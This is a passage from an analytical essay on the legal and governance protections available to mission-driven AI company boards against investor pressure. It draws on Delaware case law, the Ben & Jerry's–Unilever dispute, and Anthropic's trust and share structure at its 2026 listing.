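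The court in *Skye Mineral* awarded nothing at that stage. It ruled before any trial and asked only whether the alleged control was reasonably conceivable (Weinstein, de Wied and Jaffe 2020). The business was also a limited liability company (LLC), and fiduciary duties apply in an LLC unless its owners have clearly waived them in their agreement. OpenAI's for-profit was an LLC in 2023, but its operating agreement was never public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft could have owed it such duties.

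The most important recent case involves a much smaller shareholder. Porsche lent $2.9 million to Zync, a startup that made entertainment software for cars, through a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). Porsche also got 5% of Zync's shares and a seat on its three-member board. Zync could not issue shares or debt without the approval of Christian Knörle, the Porsche employee who held that seat.

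According to Zync, Porsche paid some instalments late, and Knörle would not act on other funding without Porsche's permission. He voted against a $10 million round that valued the company at $40 million. Porsche obtained Zync's confidential contract with Mercedes by suggesting it might lend Zync money, but it never made the loan. When a private equity fund offered $15 million, Porsche demanded that the fund cover any damages Porsche might have to pay for approving the deal. The fund refused, and Zync closed. Zync's founder believes Porsche invests in startups so it can block their growth if it doesn't want their technology.

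The judge in *Basho* also heard this case. Laster (2026), in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A*, refused to dismiss it. Zync's four claims do not depend on showing that Porsche controlled the company:

- Knörle breached his duty of loyalty as a director.
- Porsche aided and abetted that breach.
- Porsche wrongfully interfered with the two financings.
- Porsche used its veto in a way that violated the implied covenant.

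Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights* explains that, under the court's ruling, Porsche could have vetoed either deal because it was too expensive, or even because it hurt Porsche's own interests, but not "for the sole purpose of harming the Company". The shareholder agreement limited Porsche's liability for its director's conduct, but Delaware does not let parties exclude liability for intentional or bad-faith acts.

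Porsche may still win at trial, since the court assumed that Zync's account was true. Even if Porsche loses, the ruling offers a mission-driven board limited help. An investor that vetoes a funding round because it thinks the board's safety policy will cost it money is acting selfishly rather than maliciously. But a director whom that investor appointed cannot block the round simply because the investor orders it.

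### Directors whom investors choose

*In re Trados* (2013) concerned directors with ties to venture funds who approved a $60 million sale of a translation-software company. The preferred stockholders were entitled to the first $57.9 million, and a bonus plan for managers took $7.8 million, so the common stockholders got nothing. The court found that most of the directors had conflicts of interest and had made no real effort to look after the common stockholders. It still ruled for the directors because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. The company had no realistic prospect of growing enough to pay the preferred stockholders in full and have money left for the common stockholders.

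In *Nine Systems* (2014), investors with allies on the board invested in a struggling streaming company at a $4 million valuation. This cut other shareholders' combined stake from about 26% to 2%, and a few years later the company sold for $175 million. The court found that the price had been fair at the time but the process had not, and that the directors had breached their duties. Laster lists it among cases where the court awarded only nominal damages.

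Together these cases give investors' directors a reason to follow a fair process, but little reason to fear a large damages award if the price was fair. The cases therefore do little to protect a company's mission. If a venture firm's director helps push a board into releasing a product early and the share price rises, the shareholders have no financial loss to recover.

### How the 2025 amendments changed the test

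In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporate law through a bill known as SB 21. The legislature was responding to uncertainty after rulings that had widened the courts' review of deals with controlling stockholders, as Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) recounts. The old test let a judge find control by adding up many kinds of influence, including an investor's position as a major supplier or customer. Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* describes its replacement as a structured test of voting power and board appointment rights. A holder now counts as controlling only if it meets one of these conditions:

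- It has a majority of the votes in elections of directors.
- It has the right to choose a majority of the directors.
- It has at least a third of the votes, together with managerial authority that gives it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

The amendments also make it easier to approve a deal with a controlling stockholder. Either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the other stockholders can approve it, and only a deal that takes the company private needs both. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that if the company follows this procedure, directors and controlling stockholders are protected from damages and other court orders over the deal.

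Shareholders challenged the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld them in February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the legislature had not unlawfully taken power from the Court of Chancery and could remove claims that had arisen before the amendments passed.

Under the new definition, the OpenAI Foundation is a controlling stockholder because it appoints every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. Microsoft probably is not, because its stake is 27%, less than the required third, however much OpenAI depends on Microsoft's computers. Investors could therefore challenge a deal in which the Foundation favoured itself, but the Foundation could not accuse Microsoft of breaching a controller's duties.

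### Would *Basho* come out the same way today?

The ruling that Georgetown controlled the company would probably not stand. Before the financing, Georgetown had neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board. Even if it held a third of the votes, the plaintiffs would have to show it also had managerial authority, and they did not try to prove that it ran the business generally at that time.

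Davenport would still risk liability because he was a director. Disinterested directors can approve a deal in which a colleague has a conflict, but only if they know the important facts and act in good faith. Davenport had misled the board and threatened some of its members. The further award for the period after the financing also looks secure, since by then Georgetown had a majority of the votes and no independent committee was checking its deals.

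The plaintiffs could try to recover the larger sum from Georgetown itself by accusing it of aiding Davenport's breach. Weinstein and colleagues note that the official synopsis of the 2025 amendments leaves such claims untouched, and they expect plaintiffs to bring more of them. For example, *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, decided in May 2026, involved three funds that provided most of the money for a financing their board representatives had approved. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the deal eliminated the protections of an older class of shares, and that the board then shrank from ten members to four, all affiliated with the funds. The court dismissed the claim that one fund was a controlling stockholder, but allowed the claims that the funds had aided their directors' breaches to proceed.

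*Basho* would therefore probably still end in a large award, though for different reasons. The amendments matter most for an investor with no director on the board, such as Microsoft at OpenAI in November 2023. If no director has breached a duty, the investor can't be liable for aiding a breach, and the company has to rely on its contracts or on a claim of wrongful interference.

### What a mission-driven board can invoke

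Directors of an ordinary company have little legal room to put a mission first. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned 28.4% of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site whose two majority owners ran it largely as a community service. Their agreement allowed eBay to launch a competing site if it gave up some of its veto rights, and eBay did so. The majority owners, who also controlled the board, responded with measures to limit eBay's influence, including a "poison pill", which would dilute a shareholder that bought too many shares, and a share issue that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.

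The court cancelled both measures, but it let the owners stagger the directors' elections, which stopped eBay from electing a director on its own. The owners had said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture. The court said that because they had chosen a for-profit company, they could not use the pill to defend a policy of not seeking value for its shareholders. So an investor can finance a rival and still get a court to strike down the board's defences. In *Guilbeau*, the same court criticised directors for saying they had duties to "stakeholders", because a director's main duties are to the corporation and all its stockholders.

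Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation, because they must weigh its public purpose as well as profit. The law treats them as having struck a proper balance if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The law also limits who can sue directors over how they balance competing interests. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% would have been worth $19.3 billion, so a stock market listing would make the threshold far easier to reach. Members of the public who might be harmed by an unsafe model cannot bring such a suit.

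In July 2026 the court applied these rules to a financing for the first time. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had swapped debt for shares, which would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders argued that the directors should have found the best deal for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. The court refused to impose that duty, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026), because the statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh other interests as well. It also confirmed that the statute substantially protects informed and disinterested decisions. At MPower, a disinterested committee had approved the deal after taking independent advice and considering alternatives.

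The decision in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* would help directors who turned down an investor's lucrative offer for the sake of safety. It would also help directors who accepted the offer and gave up safety, provided they followed a careful process. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that this is the wrong protection for OpenAI. Delaware designed the benefit corporation for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, so its rules protect directors who depart from profit. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, so the same rules now protect its directors when they depart from the mission.

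A nonprofit's directors have a stronger argument for refusing investors' demands because their duty is to its charitable purpose, not to investors. An attorney general can press them to follow that purpose, as California's and Delaware's did at OpenAI in 2025, but cannot order a venture fund to invest or a software company to stop hiring the nonprofit's staff.

### Duress and interference with contracts

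A company that signs a deal under pressure can ask a court to undo it for economic duress. In Delaware it must show that the other side made a wrongful threat, that the threat overcame its will and that it had no adequate legal remedy. An investor's threat to withhold money it has not promised is normally lawful, even if the company will fail without the money. A bad-faith threat to break an existing contract may be wrongful. If Basho had signed with Georgetown only because Georgetown threatened to stop a loan it had promised, Basho might have been able to show a wrongful threat. It would still have had to explain why suing for the money was not an adequate remedy.

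A company can also sue someone who wrongfully persuades another party to break a contract with it, or who wrongfully ruins a deal it was likely to make. In a case like *Zync*, the company must identify the financings it lost and show that the investor interfered improperly. Ordinary competition is a defence. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a company that hires away employees who are free to leave at any time is liable only if it also does something independently wrongful, such as stealing trade secrets.

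### Which investor conduct is actionable?

| Conduct | Who could sue | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an honest markdown | Nobody | None |
| Reporting a value the investor knows is false | The investor's own backers or a regulator; perhaps the company, if the false figure ruins a deal | Fraud; interference |
| Refusing money it never promised | Nobody | None |
| Withholding money it promised | The company | Breach of contract; duress, if it extracts new terms |
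| Vetoing other funding for its own financial reasons | Usually nobody | None |
| Vetoing other funding solely to harm the company | The company | Implied covenant; interference |
| Having its director act against the company | The company or its shareholders | Disloyalty by the director; aiding by the investor |
| Funding a rival or hiring staff openly | Usually nobody | None, unless it breaks a contract |
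| Taking trade secrets to a rival | The company | Misuse of trade secrets |

Little of what investors are known to have done at OpenAI in November 2023 gave anyone grounds to sue. Talk of writing a stake down to zero is hard to challenge, because no investor is known to have reported a false figure. If Thrive had already signed a binding agreement to buy employees' shares, cancelling it could have been a breach, but the employees would have had a stronger claim than OpenAI's board.

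Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was probably lawful too. California employees may generally join a competitor, and Microsoft had no director on OpenAI's board who could have breached a duty to OpenAI. Microsoft's legal position would have been weaker if it had withheld computing power it had contracted to supply, as some investors reportedly hoped it would. OpenAI could then have sued for breach of contract and asked for an emergency court order to restore the service.

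Even a board with a good claim may never get to bring it. The claim belongs to the company, so if the directors resign under pressure, their successors decide whether to sue the investors who helped install them. Other shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but they may have gained from the change. Lawsuits are also slow. Basho's directors gave in to Georgetown in January 2014, and the appeal in the resulting lawsuit did not end until October 2019.

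The Basho plaintiffs could measure their loss in money. But if an investor forces a board to abandon a safety policy, the company's shares may rise in value, leaving no financial loss to compensate. The board would need a court order stopping the investor before the policy was abandoned, and to get one it would have to show that the investor was breaching a contract or a legal duty.

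## Is investor pressure a harm or a needed check?

Lawful pressure from investors can harm the public, but directors can also be wrong to resist it. Legal scholars disagree about which danger matters more at AI companies. Some think mission guardians give in to investors too easily, which defeats the purpose of having them. Fried and Reiter respond that guardians may also do too much, and that investors' ability to remove them is useful.

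### The argument that guardians do too little

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar, made this argument in the *Harvard Business Review* two weeks after Altman's return. Matteo Gatti summarised it on Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developing AI safely can mean giving up profit, and when as much money is at stake as at OpenAI, the profit motive is likely to win.
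2. A company can deny investors a vote, but they can still hire its people and use their knowledge elsewhere. Tallarita compared Microsoft's plan to hire Altman to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.
3. If lawyers closed every such gap, investors would prefer companies that were vaguer about whether they would pursue profit.
4. A safety-minded company must therefore leave some gaps or struggle to raise money.

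Tallarita concluded that only governments can control catastrophic risks from AI, with rules like those on nuclear proliferation. In the meantime, he thought making safety profitable was more promising than suppressing the profit motive. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he also warned that directors who are independent of investors still need some encouragement to pursue the social goal.

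OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums despite having guardians, which seems to contradict the claim about capital. But investors may have paid so much because they expected the guardians not to interfere, in which case Tallarita was right about the guardians.

Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, starting from a concern about whether AI companies produce reliable knowledge. They argue that nonprofits protect a mission but struggle to raise money, that for-profits grow easily but let quality suffer, and that hybrids such as OpenAI inherit both weaknesses. Public-interest directors usually lack shareholders' support or money of their own, they write, so their influence is "largely symbolic" (quoted in Fried and Reiter).

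Weiss says such a structure must lead to better decisions for society without driving away so much money and talent that society loses useful technology. Investors may pay less for a company's shares if they cannot control when it is sold, and founders may put in less effort if guardians can dismiss them. Weiss calls the idea "very fragile". It can work if the company depends little on any investor or supplier, the guardians are exceptionally competent, or outsiders can easily understand the technology. A frontier AI company is unlikely to meet the first or last of these conditions.

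Weiss's point about competence also supports the opposite side. Guardians with no financial stake have less reason to take risks with the public's safety, but they may know less about the product than its founders do. They could therefore block something useful as easily as approve something dangerous.

### The argument that guardians may do too much

The argument that Fried and Reiter make has five steps:

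1. Guardians choose their own successors, and their legal duties let them put the mission ahead of profit, so they answer to nobody but themselves.
2. A goal such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot design rewards that would keep guardians on course.
3. Without accountability or suitable incentives, guardians may harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble".
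4. It has already happened at two of the three companies that have had such guardians.
5. Giving investors a way to remove guardians reduces the danger, although it also weakens guardians who are right.

The argument does not apply to every company controlled by a mission-driven body. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. But the trust needs Hershey's profits to support a school, and the foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits to fund medical research and other good causes. Their missions therefore give them much the same interest in profit as other shareholders have.

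The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to sacrifice profit to carry out its mission. Its directors have some reason to want profits from its 26% stake, since they decide how to give the money away, but Fried and Reiter expect this to have only a small effect. Judging by Hershey and Novo Nordisk, freedom from investors seems not to cause double trouble unless the mission also conflicts with profit, as it did at Ben & Jerry's.

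### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000.

To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Nine of its 11 members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. Unilever appointed the other two, including the chief executive, and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity.

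For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The arrangement may have worked as intended. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would betray the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

The conflict between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors became public over sales in Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, both in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in those territories and would not renew Zinger's licence after 2022. Unilever had opposed the decision. Its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the independent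 directors publicly rejected. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law does not let a company sell in some places and refuse to sell in others, so Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

The announcement led to boycotts of Unilever, lawsuits, and criticism from American senators and the State Department. More than 30 states had laws against dealing with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.

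In June 2022 Unilever reversed the directors' decision in practice by giving Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued, and the two sides settled that December. Under the settlement, which they later amended, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with its consent, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter regard these payments as the result of hold-up by the guardians, whom Unilever could not easily remove after buying the company.

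Unilever also used money as leverage. The directors alleged in 2022 that it had refused to pay them and had withheld funds meant for charity. In 2024 they sued again, partly because Unilever had rejected the charities Mittal chose, though an arbitrator had found its first rejection reasonable. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and accused the foundation's trustees of resisting basic oversight.

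In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years on the board, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

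Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement. Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and says the shares dropped by more than a fifth in six months. Gioino's figures do not fit together well, because Unilever was worth about $150 billion beforehand, so a drop of more than a fifth would be over $30 billion.

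More importantly, neither account separates the effect of the dispute from that of Unilever's other troubles. Ben & Jerry's made its announcement on a Monday, and Unilever published disappointing results that Thursday. Fried and Reiter cite a Business Insider article from that Thursday, and its headline links a 6% fall in Unilever's shares to rising commodity prices. For a $150 billion company, a 6% fall is $9 billion, nearly the whole loss they report.

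The six-month figure is even harder to interpret. In January 2022 Unilever also tried and failed to buy the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK. When Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September, a Reuters headline mentioned the GSK "debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The investor, Nelson Peltz, had urged Jope to end the boycott, but Peltz's fund looks for companies that are already underperforming.

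Sales by pension funds explain little of the fall in Unilever's market value. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's value, and other investors bought the shares. Losing Ben & Jerry's entirely could not explain the fall either, since Fried and Reiter say the subsidiary was worth far less than Unilever lost. If the dispute did cost Unilever $10 billion, shareholders must have feared that boycotts would hurt its other brands, or decided that its managers had lost control.

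A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies between the Monday announcement and the Thursday results. Fried and Reiter offer no such comparison. The dispute certainly took up management time and cost Unilever legal fees and at least $25 million in promised payments. It may have cost billions, but that is unproven.

Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper, either this one or OpenAI's.

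### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter conclude that Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Zinger can now sell the ice cream forever. This is mostly right, but if the directors had done nothing, the sales would have continued for as long as Ben & Jerry's renewed the licence. By acting, they lost the chance to end the sales later. In return, they got money for causes they supported, and Zinger did not get the English trademarks. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

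They also argue that the decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which centred on matters such as sustainability and was supposed to be nonpartisan. But the directors could point to the mission statement, which promises to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". The mission can be read either way, which supports Fried and Reiter's point that such missions are too open-ended to control the people who interpret them.

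But the case also supports the view that guardians are weak. These directors embarrassed their owner, and Unilever could not vote them out. Yet Unilever undid their decision within a year, and Magnum forced them off the board in less than five years.

### Two failures at three companies

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and the record is too short to show how often they do. Ben & Jerry's guardians served for about 21 years before their open crisis. OpenAI has had guardians for nearly eight years, with one crisis, and Anthropic for about three and a half years, with none. Together, the three companies have had two crises in roughly 32 years, or one every 16 years. If the risk is the same at every company, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from one crisis every four years to one every 130.

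Nobody has calculated a comparable rate for ordinary boards, which also start damaging fights and choose bad strategies. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few, and adding a third does not help much.

The sample is also biased towards visible failures. Guardians who do too much cause lawsuits and headlines, but outsiders may never find out about those who approve a product they should have stopped.

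### Bad guardians or strong coercion?

People who agree on what happened at OpenAI in 2023 disagree about whom to blame. In IMD's *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity*, Michael Wade and David Bach call the board's handling of Sam Altman's dismissal "a howler of an own goal". In their view, directors who wanted to slow AI down had put its enthusiasts firmly in charge. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen describe a "management coup", which puts more of the blame on the people who overturned the decision.

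Fried and Reiter attribute the harm from the backlash to the guardians. But the threat of a mass departure, more than the dismissal itself, nearly destroyed OpenAI, and an investor's job offer made that threat more credible. If investors can turn any unwelcome decision into a disaster, guardians who defy them will always appear to have damaged both the company and the mission.

Competent directors should still have foreseen some of this reaction. OpenAI's board was badly prepared, so its defeat does not show how a better-prepared board would have fared. The investors also did not lose money in the end, since OpenAI's valuation rose more than tenfold between February 2024 and May 2026. Fried told Gioino that in retrospect the directors had put investors at risk and set back their own mission, but he was not saying they "did the wrong thing".

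### Who pays for unsafe AI?

Investors are a poor check on guardians if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose the $80 billion company from the earlier examples can release a model that would earn it $5 billion. The model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people, which would bankrupt the company. Investors can lose only what the company is worth:

expected gain to investors = $5 billion − 1% × $80 billion = $4.2 billion

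expected loss to society = 1% × $1 trillion − $5 billion = $5 billion

Investors who care only about their returns would want to release this model and remove any guardian who objected. Some investors might hesitate. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would bear part of the wider damage, and Hart and Zingales argue that shareholders care about more than money. But a venture fund is paid for its returns and gets nothing extra for avoiding a disaster.

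The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is weakest here because, as Fried and Reiter accept, AI could threaten humanity in a way ice cream could not. They also say they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot remove benefit society in OpenAI's case. Their argument is therefore more convincing as advice to investors than as a defence of investor pressure.

They have a further objection, which is that one cautious company may protect hardly anyone. If its guardians hold back a model, rivals without guardians may release something similar. Let *r* be the probability that a rival's model soon brings the same profit and the same risk. Then:

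benefit to society of holding back = (1 − r) × $5 billion

If *r* is 90%, society gains only $0.5 billion, while the company's investors still give up $4.2 billion. Holding back does more good if the company is well ahead of its rivals, or if the delay gives others time to prepare defences. Fried and Reiter think several competitors have caught up with OpenAI or may have overtaken it, which makes caution at OpenAI less valuable.

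This problem leads people on both sides towards regulation. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will install strong guardians voluntarily, and warn regulators not to rely on them doing so. A rule that applied to every company would make a rival less likely to take over a project that another company had abandoned.

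### The investors' own case

Investors can also argue that they were protecting other people. On the day of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft said it would continue to support its customers and partners. Businesses relied on OpenAI's models, and a collapse would have hurt employees who held shares and savers whose pension funds invest in venture funds. On this view, if a fund manager did nothing while a board risked all this without a proper explanation, they would have failed the people whose money was at stake.

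This is a good reason to demand an explanation and delay a share purchase until one arrives, but a weaker reason to demand that the directors resign before anyone has examined their evidence. Unlike OpenAI's customers, its investors had accepted that the mission came first, so the customers had a stronger claim to protection. But Microsoft's job offer had added to the danger those customers faced.

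### What evidence would settle it?

Better evidence would have to show how investors respond to a well-explained safety decision, and whether the guardians they overrule tend to be right.

| Evidence | Expected if guardians mainly do too little | Expected if guardians often do too much |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' response when guardians publish a specific safety reason for a costly decision | They push just as hard | They accept sound reasons and resist weak ones |
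| Later assessment of decisions that guardians dropped under pressure | Most would have prevented serious harm | Most would have cost a lot and prevented little |
| Long-run record of companies where investors can remove guardians, compared with those where they cannot | More safety measures abandoned | Fewer crises, with similar safety |

The comparison between companies will take many years, because so few have guardians. Evidence about individual decisions could come much sooner. OpenAI could publish what delays its safety committee has requested, what they cost and how investors reacted. If investors knew the reasons and accepted a substantial loss, that would count against the claim that investor pressure inevitably makes guardians give in. If the delays cost almost nothing, they would be weak evidence of what happens when safety and profit seriously conflict.

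## Anthropic's trust, its investors and its stock market listing

Anthropic has had a trust to protect its mission since 2023. There has been no open crisis, so nobody has yet seen investors try to defeat the trust. The evidence on investor pressure comes mainly from the company's governance rules, which it rewrote before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and from its conduct during a dispute with the Pentagon.

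### The trust's original design

Morley, Berger and Simmerman drafted the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers and explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust received special Class T shares, which at first let it elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions by the board.

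Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, meaning it exists to further a goal rather than to hold property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure the company combines profit with its mission, so they are less free to disregard investors than OpenAI's nonprofit directors were in 2023.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each serves a one-year term. Trustees can ask the company for information, but it may refuse if answering would expose customers' confidential data or take far more effort than it was worth. They may therefore not learn of a danger they need to act on, a problem OpenAI's directors also had.

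### The failsafe before the listing

Under the 2023 rules, there were three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

The failsafe is the stockholders' power to act alone. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, until November 2025 this required either 75% of the votes or majorities of particular kinds of stock, including the founders'. Non-voting preferred stock did not count. Morley and colleagues add that the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment to the mission mattered more.

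Critics worried that a few large holders could reach the threshold. In one scenario, an activist fund buys enough shares to strip the trust of its powers, installs managers who care only about profit, and sells once the price has risen. They also pointed to Amazon's and Google's large stakes. Excluding non-voting stock from the count partly addresses this concern, since Amazon has described its preferred stock in Anthropic as non-voting.

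But the exclusion also lets the owners of a smaller share of the company remove the guardians. Suppose suppliers own 28% of a company in non-voting stock. The voting shareholders own the other 72%, so three quarters of their votes, enough to remove the guardians, represent only 54% of the company.

One critic suggested giving each shareholder votes equal to the square root of the number of shares they hold. An investor with 10,000 shares would then have 100 votes, while 100 employees with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes in total. This would favour staff over large funds, although a fund could avoid this by splitting its shares among many shell companies.

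The case for the failsafe is that it gives trustees a reason to behave sensibly and investors some protection if they don't. Fried and Reiter make a general argument of this kind, and Morley and colleagues describe the trust as a modest experiment that needed room for correction. That is reasonable for a new institution, but the public could not check how the correction worked. As late as October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

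### What changed with the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The exhibits included the trust and founder agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic described a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock.

| Stock | Who holds it | Votes | What ends or changes the votes |
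|---|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No end date |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Class A | The public, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% | No end date |
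| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | A holder who joins a rival loses the stock |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

According to loops, the board had seven seats just before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats and had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Because of that vacancy, the trust's directors held only half of the six occupied seats in early October,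 and Anthropic's chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust still chooses four directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval. The general shareholder vote, which the founders control, now decides the other three. Preferred shareholders no longer have a seat of their own, so investors have less formal power than before.

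Anthropic prepared the founders' extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic sells or how many of their own shares the founders give away.

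Anthropic's founders lose control of the Class F share's vote if most of them cannot agree on how to cast it. The vote then follows the split among Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At OpenAI in 2023, one co-founder voted to dismiss another. A similar rift at Anthropic could give ordinary shareholders the deciding vote on three directors during a dispute about safety.

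Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their share disappears, the directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows anyone trying to take over the board. Even if someone who did not share the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

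### Who the trustees are

In October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Stubbs joined in October, so half the trustees were new when the company listed. The trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he is not on Lichtenberg's October list.

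None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may choose competent directors but struggle to tell whether those directors have understood a technical warning.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and replace the directors they chose. It is less clear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not recall any explicit instruction to leave that decision to the board. Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble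 of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The founders are close to the process of choosing trustees. The trustees vote on new trustees but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

### Who can overrule the trust now

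The listing left in place a way to overrule the trust, but it is very different from the one critics feared. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on certain limited matters through their Class E stock, which carries no right to profits. An activist fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lack the founders' and employees' votes. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

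Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, according to Zinner's figures, which exclude the underwriters' extra shares. They hold non-voting Class N stock, which largely answers the worry about their influence.

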